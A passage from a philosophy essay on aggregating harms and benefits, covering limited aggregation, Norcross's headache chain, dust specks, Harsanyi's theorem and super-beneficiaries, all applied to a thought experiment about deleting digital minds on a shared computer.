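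The obvious remedy is to measure every claim against the most serious claim on either side, so that equal claims either all count or all don't. Tomlin gives another example for this version, in which a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. Their ethics adviser tells them to save the 100, whose claims are relevant and outweigh those of the ten. On the way, the crew learn that the group of 100 also includes a dying person. Although they could now save a life as well, the adviser tells them to turn round. Her greater danger makes the mild impairments too minor to count, and the claims of the ten outweigh hers alone, so the crew abandon her.

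Tomlin tries two further rules. One lets a claim count if it is at least as strong as any other claim that counts. Suppose the crew are about to save a dying person instead of a huge crowd facing mild impairment. They then find someone beside her who faces the same mild impairment as the crowd. That person's claim is relevant to the equal claims in the crowd, so it counts, and the crowd's claims count with it. The crew now save the crowd instead of the dying person, which is what limited aggregation was meant to prevent.

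He fears that every rule will either give equal claims unequal weight or let an extra person make a group less worth saving. His examples are stronger than the familiar objection that a third group can change the choice between two others. Defenders answer that objection by saying it would be disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of trivial benefits. But it is hard to see how abandoning the dying person in the lifeboat case respects her.

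Some philosophers still think they can repair the view. In a 2021 article, Kirsten Mann defended measuring each claim against the strongest opposing claim. Mann (2026), a doctoral thesis, develops and defends limited aggregation at greater length.

The simple deletion case avoids Tomlin's problem because the pianist is alone on one side and the survivors all have equal claims. Real minds would have unequal claims. A friend of the pianist might lose a small pleasure if she stopped, and some survivors might need the extra computing to finish something they had worked on for years. The operator would then have to decide whose interests to count, using one of the rules that Tomlin attacks.

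### One large choice or many small ones

*Always Aggregate* (Horton, 2018) extends Tomlin's argument into a dilemma and concludes that people should add up all claims. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) retells the dilemma with hospital wards. In this version, five people about to lose a limb outweigh one dying man, and a thousand people about to lose a finger outweigh a hundred facing paraplegia. A lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death.

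Suppose the hospital merges the two losing wards, and also the two winning ones. It can now save either the dying man and the hundred people facing paraplegia, or the five limbs and the thousand fingers. It seems the two winning groups should still win when combined. But the same merged groups could have formed differently. If the choice had first been between the dying man and the thousand fingers, he would have won. If a hundred people facing paraplegia then joined him, while only five people about to lose a limb joined the others, his side should surely still win. Defenders of limited aggregation have to give up one of these two natural thoughts.

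Hart gives up the first. A football team can lose even if each of its players is better than the opponent he faces, because players affect one another, and Hart thinks claims do too. His rule is to match each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. In the merged wards, the five lost limbs are matched with some of the paraplegia claims, which leaves nothing to outweigh the dying man's claim. The thousand fingers are irrelevant to his death, so his side wins. Hart thinks this gives each person a better justification, because it is more respectful to tell someone about to lose a limb that others were facing paraplegia than to tell someone facing paraplegia that the doctors were busy saving fingers.

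Horton replies to this kind of answer with a case in which a rescuer has two switches on her left and two on her right, each of which saves one group. If she can't reach both pairs at once, she makes two separate choices, and so saves the limbs and then the fingers. With slightly longer arms, she could make one combined choice and save the dying man and the people facing paraplegia. But her reach should make no difference to whom she ought to save. Hart answers that the length of her arms doesn't matter, because she can choose freely on each side and so the choices stay separate even if she can make them at the same moment. In the merged wards, saving one group rules out saving another, so the choices belong together.

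A problem remains when separate choices add up to a bad result. Horton (2020) gives an example in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. Curing someone's headache is worth a minute risk to another person's life, as people assume when they drive to the chemist for aspirin. But if someone cures a vast number of headaches, each at a tiny risk to a different person, it may be almost certain that at least one of those people will die. Someone who accepts limited aggregation approves each cure, but would refuse to cure all the headaches in a single choice if it meant that one person would almost certainly die.

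Wu uses an example to show that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Six islands are in danger, and a rescuer knows she will have to choose between two of them on each of three days.

| Day | She saves | She could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Twenty arms outweigh a life, and twenty fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. So the rescuer makes the choice in the middle column each day. By Wednesday night, she has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. She would have saved twice as many of each by making the opposite choices.

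Wu nevertheless defends limited aggregation by denying that a series of acceptable choices must lead to an acceptable result. Someone who can't rank coffee and tea because she likes them in such different ways may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. Each choice is reasonable, but she ends up with the same drinks and two dollars less than she could have had. She was free to choose differently, though, whereas the rescuer was required to make each bad choice. Wu's other example does involve requirements. A person in great pain may have to bear one more second of it to spare a hundred others an hour, but she can't be morally required to bear decades of pain one second at a time.

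These examples show that good single choices don't always combine well. They make the islands easier to accept without making the outcome look better. A rescuer who knows on Sunday what all three choices will be has a strong reason to plan for the larger rescue. In another paper, Wu rejects the compromise and argues that people must choose between the extremes.

The same difficulty arises on a machine with a million minds. Deleting one gives each survivor 26 minutes, so an operator who treats that gain as irrelevant may not delete anyone. Deleting 10,000 at once gives each of the other 990,000 six months, the same gain as from deleting one mind out of a hundred. If six months is relevant there, it should be relevant here. The operator would then be allowed to delete 10,000 minds together but not any one of them alone.

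A defender could judge the policy as a whole instead of each deletion separately. Tomlin suggests this for health care, where one untreated minor ailment is trivial but a lifetime of them may not be. This would make the two ways of deleting 10,000 minds equally acceptable. But each deleted mind could complain that her own deletion gave nobody more than 26 minutes. The defender would be using the other 9,999 deletions to make her loss look worthwhile, though she gains nothing from them.

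In *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), Parfit argued against limited aggregation by imagining the same choice made repeatedly. Suppose that in a community of just over a million people, someone repeatedly gives one person an extra year instead of giving everyone else an extra minute, until each person has had a turn. Everyone gains one year, but would have gained about two years if the minutes had been chosen each time. This objection is powerful when the same people receive all the small benefits, but weaker against the pianist's complaint, because a deleted mind gets no minutes from later deletions.

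### Teeth, surgery and the Oregon list

Public health systems face similar choices between small benefits to many people and large benefits to a few. In 1990, Oregon's Health Services Commission published a draft list ranking about 1,600 treatments to help the state decide which ones its health programme for people on low incomes would cover. David Hadorn described the results in *Setting health care priorities in Oregon* (1991).

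The commission ranked each treatment by

cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts),

with the lowest figure first. Quality of life ran from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and a survey of Oregon residents helped to set the values in between. Capping a damaged tooth cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years. Surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman, cost about $4,015 and gave an improvement of 0.71 for 48 years. Their scores were almost equal, at about 118 dollars for each year of full health, and the tooth came out one place higher, at 371 against 372. Splints for jaw pain also ranked just above surgery for appendicitis.

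The ranking follows from adding up small benefits. The price of one operation would pay for about 105 tooth caps, which together would produce 33.6 years of full health, compared with 34.1 from the operation. An operator who ranks minds by how much satisfaction they produce per unit of computing would use nearly the same method.

The public reaction was hostile, and the commission dropped the formula. The list it published in 1991 had 709 entries in 17 categories, with treatments that prevent death and allow full recovery at the top. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments mainly by their benefit, then moved some by hand. Cost now had little influence on the ranking.

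Hadorn attributed the reaction to the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person in danger if they can. Limited aggregation differs slightly, because it applies even if nobody knows who is in danger. Some of the draft's estimates of cost and benefit were also crude. Better estimates might have removed some of the stranger results, but they would not have removed the principle that enough tooth caps are worth more than a life.

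Limited aggregation would not have given the commission a simple alternative. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million that could buy either two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital can afford to help any two of these patients, so no two individual claims compete in Voorhoeve's sense, and his rule as it stands does not determine what the hospital should buy.

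Applying the rule to budgets creates another difficulty. Suppose a hospital can cheaply save one dying patient and cheaply treat a large crowd with mild impairments, but treating some patients with severe impairments is very expensive. If the hospital measures every claim against death, it saves the dying patient and spends the rest on the severe impairments, ignoring the crowd. But the hospital will save the dying patient either way, so it has no reason to ignore the crowd, whose combined claims would outweigh those of the severely impaired patients.

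Many people also seem reluctant to add up small benefits. *How do people balance death against lesser burdens?* reports a survey that asked 389 people, chosen to represent the United Kingdom's population, which patients should have priority. When the groups were the same size, 56% always put the more severe condition first. Most of these people rejected unlimited aggregation when the groups differed in size. Earlier surveys had often used small, unrepresentative samples or misleading questions.

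The other 44% are harder to fit into this debate. Total utilitarians and defenders of limited aggregation agree that a rescuer choosing between two groups of equal size should prevent the greater harm, but these people didn't always choose that. If they thought about minds as they did about patients, some of them might let the pianist lose 50 years to save one other mind from losing much less.

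## Headaches against a life, and a lottery for deletion: the arguments for adding up

Many people who refuse to weigh headaches against a life will weigh them against a sprained ankle, and *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) builds its argument on this. Hardly anyone believes that one person's sprain is worse than mild headaches for billions of people, as it would be if anything worse than a mild headache were worse than any number of them. So enough headaches can outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains can likewise outweigh a broken ankle, and Norcross thinks this continues all the way up to death.

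### From one death to ten billion headaches

The table runs the argument in the other direction. The harms are Norcross's, and the numbers are illustrative. "Better" means less bad.

| Step | This outcome | is better than this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 death | 100 severe mutilations |
| 2 | 100 severe mutilations | 10,000 broken legs |
| 3 | 10,000 broken legs | 1 million broken ankles |
| 4 | 1 million broken ankles | 100 million mild ankle sprains |
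| 5 | 100 million mild ankle sprains | 10 billion mild headaches |

The argument assumes that every row is true, and anyone who doubts a row can raise the numbers. It also assumes that "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It follows that one death is better than ten billion headaches. Norcross concludes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, should allow someone to kill an innocent person to prevent enough headaches.

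An operator could build the same kind of chain out of lost years. The pianist loses 50 years if she is deleted. It seems worse for three minds to lose 25 years each, and worse again for nine minds to lose 12.5 years each. After twenty such steps, about 3.5 billion minds lose 25 minutes each. If every step is right, this outcome is worse than deleting the pianist.

But a machine with a million minds offers only a million gains of about that size. The steps were easy to accept because each one tripled the number of minds and halved the loss, which made the total loss half as large again. To end with a million minds, the number can only double at each step, which keeps the total at 50 years. People who don't already add up years have no obvious reason to think that two losses of 25 years are as bad as one loss of 50. Norcross's argument implies that some number of small losses outweighs a life,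 but whether deletion is justified depends on exactly how many it takes. When all the minds are equally happy, the survivors' gains never add up to more than the deleted mind's share, so someone could accept the whole chain and still reject every deletion of this kind.

### Ways to break the chain

The simplest way out is to reject one of the rows. In *Headaches, lives and value*, Dorsey (2009) defends a form of lexical superiority, the idea that no quantity of a lesser good can match a greater one. He argues from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life.

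This view has a consequence that is hard to accept wherever the chain breaks. If the first row is false, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about this can honestly believe it. If a later row is false, some injury is worse than any number of slightly milder ones, which he finds even less plausible. For lost years, a defender might put the break where losses become too short to stop anyone from finishing a project, but even when a million minds each lose only 26 minutes, a few of them fail to finish something they otherwise would have, as the example of the year-long projects showed.

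Another answer is that headaches and deaths are incomparable, meaning that neither outcome is better and they are not equally good. This gives the victim little protection. The killing is permissible if an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better. If an act must instead be at least as good as every alternative, the killing is wrong, but so is letting the headaches continue.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin accept the steps but question whether "worse than" is transitive. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes one of Rachels's examples, which compares possible outcomes for one person. The first is a year of excruciating agony, the second is 100 years of slightly milder pain, and the third is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, but many people would prefer the last, 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain, to the year of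 agony. Because only one person suffers, the separateness of persons can't explain the puzzle.

Temkin's version begins with two years of torture in a very long life. Each step makes the pain milder but doubles its length, until it is no worse than a hangnail. Norcross points out that a sequence with 25 lives would end with a hangnail lasting more than 32 million years. Two years of torture in a life that long is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in a life of 80 years. He doubts that anyone's intuitions about such lives are reliable.

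He also argues that enough hangnail pain must be as bad as the torture. Suppose a life of 1,000 years, blissful apart from two years of torture, is as good as a life of 100 years with a constant hangnail. Suppose also that another 10,000 blissful years would be as good as another 10,900 with a hangnail. Lisa chooses the first option both times, and Bart chooses the second. Both live for 11,000 years, Lisa with two years of torture and Bart with a constant hangnail. Neither chose worse at either stage, so Norcross concludes that neither has a worse life. This assumes that equally good stretches always combine into equally good lives, which someone who has already given up transitivity may not accept either.

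Giving up transitivity makes some choices impossible to get right. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley with three cars. The driver can send all three down a track where they will kill one person, one where they will break a million people's legs, or one where they will give ten billion people headaches. If he does nothing, one car goes down each track and all three things happen. Suppose he thinks the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whatever he does, another option would have been better. In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), a discussion of Temkin's book, Shelly Kagan agrees that people's beliefs about such cases conflict. Most of Temkin's examples don't incline Kagan to abandon transitivity, but one involving infinity troubles him.

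Small steps are also puzzling when nobody can feel them. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he never feels any difference between one setting and the next. By the end he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Norcross answers that some steps must have made him worse off, even if he couldn't tell which, because he wouldn't be screaming at 1,000 if no step had ever made him scream more.

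The same reply applies to survivors who run one part in a million faster and can't notice the difference. Ten thousand such speed-ups make them about one per cent faster, which amounts to six extra months of life over 50 years. If those six months have value, at least some of the unnoticed speed-ups must have value too.

### Dust specks

In a blog post of 30 October 2007, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between torturing one person for 50 years and putting a speck of dust into the eyes of 3^^^3 people. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents of about 7.6 trillion threes. He excluded any further effects from the specks, such as car crashes, and argued for the torture.

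A commenter on a repost of *Torture vs. Dust Specks* argues for this answer, and a small example can illustrate the argument. Four people already have 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of pain. Giving each of them one more unit leaves them with 1, 2, 3 and 4. Giving all four units to the first person leaves them with 4, 1, 2 and 3. Both outcomes have the same four amounts of pain, distributed differently among the same people, so someone who cares equally about everyone has no reason to prefer either.

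This works for lost life as well. Suppose the pianist has 50 years left, while the futures of the other 99 minds rise in equal steps of about six months, from zero to 49.5 years. If deleting her gives each of them one more step, the list of futures is the same before and after, with one mind at zero, one at about six months, and so on up to 50 years. An impartial operator who looks only at that list should be indifferent.

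In the central case, though, all hundred minds start with 50 years. Deleting the pianist replaces an equal distribution with one in which she gets nothing and the others get slightly more. To apply the argument there, the operator must assume that six months are worth the same at any point in a life and no matter how much time anyone else has. A prioritarian rejects the first part. Someone who believes in limited aggregation can object even to the staggered case, because the list of futures leaves out who loses 50 years and who gains six months.

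*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends adding up the specks. One reader objects in the comments that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are separate events that never come together in one mind. But as Parfit replied to Taurek, there can be more suffering without anyone feeling the total.

Another reply to the puzzle is that the total badness of specks approaches a limit as their number grows, and that the torture is worse than that limit. This keeps transitivity and lets every extra speck make things worse. But it also means that a speck in one woman's eye matters less if enough strangers have specks in theirs, though it hurts her just as much.

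People may be unable to imagine 3^^^3 people. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that torture must be worse, but it is not evidence that adding up the harms gives the right answer. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky discusses Paul Gowder's point that utilitarianism and the preference for the specks both depend on intuition.

### A drive to buy headache tablets

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) also gives an argument that uses no chain of injuries. He compares three outcomes: one person dies, five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, or those five million each have a moderate headache for 24 hours. He thinks the death is better than the risks, which would kill five people on average and have less than a one per cent chance of killing nobody. He also thinks the risks are better than the headaches, because people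 sensibly accept the risk of driving to the chemist for a painkiller. If both comparisons are right, one death is better than five million headaches.

Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, describe a unit for such risks, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years to live, one micromort shortens expected life by about 26 minutes. That is a small loss for avoiding a day of pain. If five million people each take this risk, they lose a total of about 250 expected years, or five lives of 50 years.

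Norcross had already made a similar argument about roads. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year, yet most people don't think the government has to impose one. They seem to accept some deaths for the convenience of many drivers.

Norcross considers several differences between raising the speed limit and killing someone to cure headaches. Nobody can identify the people who would have lived under a lower limit, but a law ordering the execution of two people to be picked at random tomorrow is no better than one naming two people picked today. Many victims accepted the risk of driving, but children and pedestrians often had no choice, and exhaust fumes kill people who never go near a car. People who raise the limit also let others die without intending their deaths. He replies with the case of Fred, who can cure a town's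 headaches only if he catches a train, and will miss it if he stops to save a drowning baby. If Fred leaves the baby, he neither kills it nor intends its death, but most people would still condemn him.

These replies are fairly convincing individually. The drive to the chemist is still unlike Fred's choice, because the driver runs the risk for her own benefit. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013) keeps that feature and does not rely on the transitivity of "better than", which many non-consequentialists would not accept as a guide to what people may do.

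In Dougherty's example, a patient has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to save her but will leave her with a headache. The other will probably cure the headache too, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. He argues that if a doctor may give the second antidote to one patient, she may give it to any number in turn. Once enough patients have taken the second antidote, about one in every billion will almost certainly have died, while the others will have avoided headaches. As in Horton's example, accepting each tiny risk conflicts with refusing to trade a life for headaches.

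Parfit said that people shouldn't ignore a tiny risk when they take it very many times. Dougherty thinks this confuses separate decisions. If you wonder on your way to work whether you left the gas on, the risk of carrying on today doesn't depend on how often you carried on last year. He doesn't say which belief we should give up. People may be equally bad at imagining a billion headaches and a one-in-a-billion chance.

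### The deletion lottery

On the shared computer, the operator could offer all hundred minds a lottery. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of deletion and a 99 in 100 chance of running at 100/99 of its present speed until the machine stops. The expected length of a mind's future is

0.99 × 50.505 + 0.01 × 0 = 50 subjective years,

the same as without the lottery. The risk is 10,000 micromorts, far more than anyone runs on a trip to the chemist. With a million minds on the larger machine, each would run a risk of one micromort for 26 extra minutes, and the expectation would again be unchanged.

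Whether a mind should enter depends on what it values. The table gives the value of each option in the mind's own terms.

| What the mind values | No lottery | Lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| The square root of its years | 7.071 | 7.036 | Refuses |
| Years beyond the fiftieth at 0.8 of the others | 50 | 49.9 | Refuses |
| Finishing a work that takes 50.3 years | No chance | 99% chance | Accepts |
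| Every year equally, with a running cost of 0.05 units per mind | 47.5 | 47.525 | Accepts |

A mind that values the square root of its years is averse to risk. It would want to run about two per cent faster, rather than one per cent, before it accepted the same chance of deletion. In the last row, the lottery adds only nine days to the mind's expected future, so even a slightly risk-averse mind would have a reason to refuse.

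A mind that really is indifferent must also be indifferent to much larger gambles. If the operator held 99 draws one after another at the start, each mind would have a 1 in 100 chance of living for 5,000 years and would otherwise be deleted immediately, so its expected lifespan would still be 50 years. Lewis's choice between 70 certain years and a one-in-ten chance of 700 was similar, and few people would take such a gamble.

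Even if all hundred minds were eager to enter the lottery, that would not justify an operator in skipping the draw and deleting the pianist. She might have accepted a 1 in 100 risk of deletion because she would probably gain six months. Without the draw she can gain nothing, and the other minds' willingness to risk their lives doesn't oblige her to give up hers.

An operator who does hold the draw has a better defence. Dougherty considers the view that someone may let a person die to give many others a small benefit only if the act is in everyone's interest at the time. On this view, the order of events matters. If pressing one button both selects a mind and deletes it, pressing it could be in the interest of all hundred minds. But if the operator draws the pianist's name, reads it and then deletes her, the deletion is against her interest when it happens. James Lenman, whom Dougherty discusses,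 imagines a similar case in which a government holds a lottery, rewards the winners and sends the police to kill the losers.

Dougherty thinks the single button can also be wrong. He imagines a roulette wheel that sends antidotes to a billion poisoned people. The person running it can load a billion vials of an antidote that saves lives but doesn't help with headaches, or one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures headaches. Before the wheel spins, the second choice is in everyone's interest if avoiding a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death. But it guarantees that one person will die, and Dougherty thinks it is plainly wrong. The deletion lottery is similar because the draw makes one deletion certain. If the hundred minds each ran a separate 1 in 100 risk instead, there would be about a 37% chance that they all survived.

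Real consent still matters, because a mind that understood the odds and chose to enter has less to complain about than one that never heard of the lottery. But it might withdraw its consent after losing, and the operator would then be holding it to an agreement to die that it no longer accepts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument in 1955 that closes the gap between the lottery and the pianist, if its assumptions are right. It appears in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three assumptions for a fixed group of people:

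1. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall follows expected utility theory, so the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse for each individual follows the same theory.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

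The third is known as the Pareto condition. Together the assumptions imply that

overall value = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N u_N + b,

where u₁ is the first individual's utility, a₁ is the weight it gets, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The weights are all positive. Mongin (1994) states the result with a weaker third assumption, that two lotteries are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. That version still gives a weighted sum, but doesn't ensure that the weights are positive.

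Utility here is meant in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's technical sense, which measures how good outcomes are by comparing them with gambles. If a mind finds a guaranteed 20 years as good as an even chance of 50 years or none, then 20 years have half the utility of 50, if zero years have zero utility.

The deletion lottery shows how the assumptions combine. Suppose every mind finds the lottery exactly as good as 50 certain years. The Pareto condition then makes the lottery as good overall as deleting nobody. By the first assumption, the lottery's overall value is the average value of its hundred outcomes, each of which deletes a different mind. If it makes no difference overall which mind is deleted, the outcomes are all equally good, so each one, including the deletion of the pianist, is as good as deleting nobody.

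Anyone who would allow the lottery but thinks deleting the pianist makes things worse has to reject part of the argument. Peter Diamond questioned whether a ranking of what is better overall has to obey expected utility theory. A fair draw might be better than picking the pianist because it gives every mind a chance, so a lottery could be better than any of its possible results. Greaves also mentions an argument against the Pareto condition by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, which appeals to what one would decide with full information. The operator knows that the draw will take 50 years from some mind. If he would refuse to delete that mind once he knew its name, whichever mind it was, he arguably has reason to refuse before he knows.

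#### The weights

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. If the pianist's utility counts twice as much as anyone else's, deleting her loses 100 and gains 50, which is consistent with all three assumptions. Ordinary utilitarianism also requires assuming that everyone counts equally and explaining what makes gains to different minds equal. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen notes the standard criticism that the weights can't be separated from the utilities. Doubling the pianist's weight has the same effect as doubling all the numbers on her utility scale, and her choices between gambles are the same on either scale.

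Harsanyi's own answer was to imagine an impartial observer with an equal chance of being in anyone's place. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which such an observer would rank outcomes by everyone's average utility. In the deletion case, the average has to include the deleted mind. If each year is equally good, the average is 50 years both before and after the deletion. Leaving out the deleted mind would wrongly raise the average afterward to 50.505.

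The observer would also favour some deletions that their victims would never accept. Suppose 99 minds each get 50 units of enjoyment from life and one gets 25. The average is 49.75 units if the operator deletes nobody and 50 if he deletes the less happy mind. An observer who might turn out to be anyone therefore gains a quarter of a unit from the deletion, but the less happy mind knows which one it is and loses 25 units.

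#### Utility and well-being

The main objection to treating the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism comes from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, while Harsanyi adds up numbers that describe how people rank gambles. Both measures put outcomes in the same order for each person, but the gaps between outcomes needn't be the same size. A mind might get equal good from every year of life, yet refuse a coin flip between 20 years and 80 when it could have 50 for certain. On Sen and Weymark's view, its utilities would then understate how much the later years are worth.

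Greaves replies that, before decision theory offered a method, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. On her account, earlier utilitarians' talk of amounts was ambiguous between several scales, and Harsanyi was entitled to pick one. She concludes that the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also defend the theorem against Sen, but they start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then implies that outcomes are evaluated by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

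If Harsanyi's measure is right, the operator can no longer assume that 99 gains of six months equal one loss of 50 years. For a hundred identical minds, deleting one raises the sum of utility only if each of them would prefer the lottery to 50 certain years. Minds whose utility is the square root of their years would refuse the lottery, and deleting one of them lowers the sum from 707.1 to 703.6. A prioritarian could reach the same figures, but here the sum falls because the minds themselves are reluctant to gamble, and a utilitarian who measures satisfaction this way has to count that fall against the deletion.

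## A mind's computing is given to one happier mind, existing or new

So far the pianist's computing has gone to 99 other minds, each of which gains about six months. If the operator gives all of it to one of them instead, that mind runs at twice human speed and gets 100 more subjective years instead of 50. It gains as much time as she loses. The operator is no longer adding up small benefits, so limited aggregation is no longer a reason against deleting her.

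If the two minds are equally happy, the total stays the same. But if the recipient enjoys each year ten times as much as she does, the operator removes 50 units of satisfaction and adds 500. By premise 5, it makes no difference who gets the satisfaction, so the deletion improves the outcome by 450 units.

### Nozick's monster and Parfit's doubt

The same reasoning applies to the other 98 minds, because the recipient would gain more from their computing than they would lose. If the operator deletes them all, the last mind gets 5,000 years worth 50,000 units, whereas the hundred minds together would have had 5,450 units. The last mind is then an example of Nozick's utility monster. He thought utilitarians should be embarrassed that their theory seems to require everyone to be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

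Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. He thought a vast population raised a similar problem more clearly, since we can easily imagine more people. Shulman and Bostrom answer in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a larger population is only one of several ways digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources.

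Parfit's doubt matters less on the shared computer, because the happiest mind there ends up with all the computing even if it is only slightly happier than the rest.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does. They avoid the word "monster", which could insult a being that merely has great needs or a great capacity for happiness. They use "super-patient" for a being whose interests would count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans. The argument for deletion requires only a super-beneficiary, because the argument is compatible with giving every mind's satisfaction equal importance.

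### How one mind could get more from the same resources

The simplest way for a mind to get more life from the same resources is to need less to keep it running. A digital mind doesn't need food or housing, and it needn't suffer from disease or bad weather. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The pianist and her neighbours are all programs, so none of them has this advantage over the others. But if another mind needed only half as much computing as she does for each subjective year, it would get two years from the computing she uses for one.

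Running faster would give a digital mind more years of experience, without making any of them better. Humans soon run out of ways to turn money into a better life, and a billionaire can't buy another thousand years. A digital mind could, by paying for more hardware, so it could go on benefiting from extra computing long after more money would have stopped helping a human.

Designers might also improve the balance of pleasure over pain. Evolution shaped human feelings to help people reproduce, so people enjoy eating less once they are full, and they get bored of repeated pleasures. Pain may also be more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineered minds would not need these limits, and might enjoy pleasures as intense as the worst human pain.

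If satisfaction means fulfilled desire, a designer could create a mind with desires that are very easy to fulfil. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a desire that there be at least fourteen stars and a desire that someone press a red button at least once. Some philosophers would not count such desires, because the desires are unreasonable or have no connection to the mind's emotions. A designer could get around many such restrictions by giving the mind ordinary desires for friendship and achievement, then fulfilling them in a virtual world.

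It's less clear why a mind that wants fourteen stars should get the pianist's computing. It already has what it wants, and running faster wouldn't add any stars. The extra computing helps only if desires count for more the longer they last in subjective time, as Bostrom argued in his paper on desires. Making a mind's desires stronger, rather than easier to fulfil, raises the problem of comparing different minds' utility scales. Some methods solve this by giving every mind an equal say, but Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind.

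Shulman and Bostrom think there are so many routes to super-beneficiaries that at least one will probably work. That is a good reason to expect super-beneficiaries of some kind, but an operator would still have to identify one. A mind that takes no pleasure in anything and wants only for a button to be pressed might be a super-beneficiary if fulfilled desires are what matter, but gain nothing if pleasure is what matters.

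### Sharing with a mind that always gains more

Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would say that humans should give them everything, and let humanity die out when it was no longer useful to them. Shulman and Bostrom think following this rule naively could be disastrous for humans. But they also think ignoring super-beneficiaries' interests could be a moral catastrophe, because so much well-being would depend on how others treated them.

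People who reject utilitarianism can't easily avoid the problem. Suppose a government pays every citizen a basic income, and digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans. If these minds multiply quickly, equal payments soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead aims for equal benefits, most of the money goes to minds with low living costs, because the same amount can buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. The government would have to favour humans or restrict how many copies of themselves digital minds could make.

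Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer that even 0.01% would be enormous by present standards.

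Without that growth, the compromise can't satisfy both sides. The shared computer will only ever produce 5,000 subjective years, and 0.01% of that is half a year, or less than two days for each of the 99 minds. If the operator instead lets every mind keep its original share, the total is only 11% of what the super-beneficiary could produce alone.

Even with growth, the super-beneficiaries might later break the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They admit that people might object to engineering a mind's consent, as many would object to choosing a child's loyalties by editing its genes. But programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so they may have no neutral option.

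### Replacing the pianist with a new mind

The recipient could also be a mind that doesn't exist yet. The operator deletes the pianist, starts a new mind on her share of the computer and runs it at human speed for the remaining 50 years.

This argument began with farm animals. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, quotes the essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote in 1896 that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the replaceability argument, which holds that killing an animal is acceptable if another takes its place and has at least as pleasant a life. He thinks total utilitarians who value pleasure must accept this in principle, because they treat animals like containers of pleasure, and breaking a container doesn't matter if its contents can be poured into another without spilling. He adds that the comparison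 is imperfect, because pleasure can't exist apart from a mind that feels it.

The replaceability argument also applies to humans. Singer imagines parents who have their child cloned to provide organs later in life. The clones never develop beyond the mental level of an infant, and they live happily until someone painlessly kills them. They would not have existed without the demand for organs, so anyone who uses the argument to defend eating meat would seem to have to accept this practice too.

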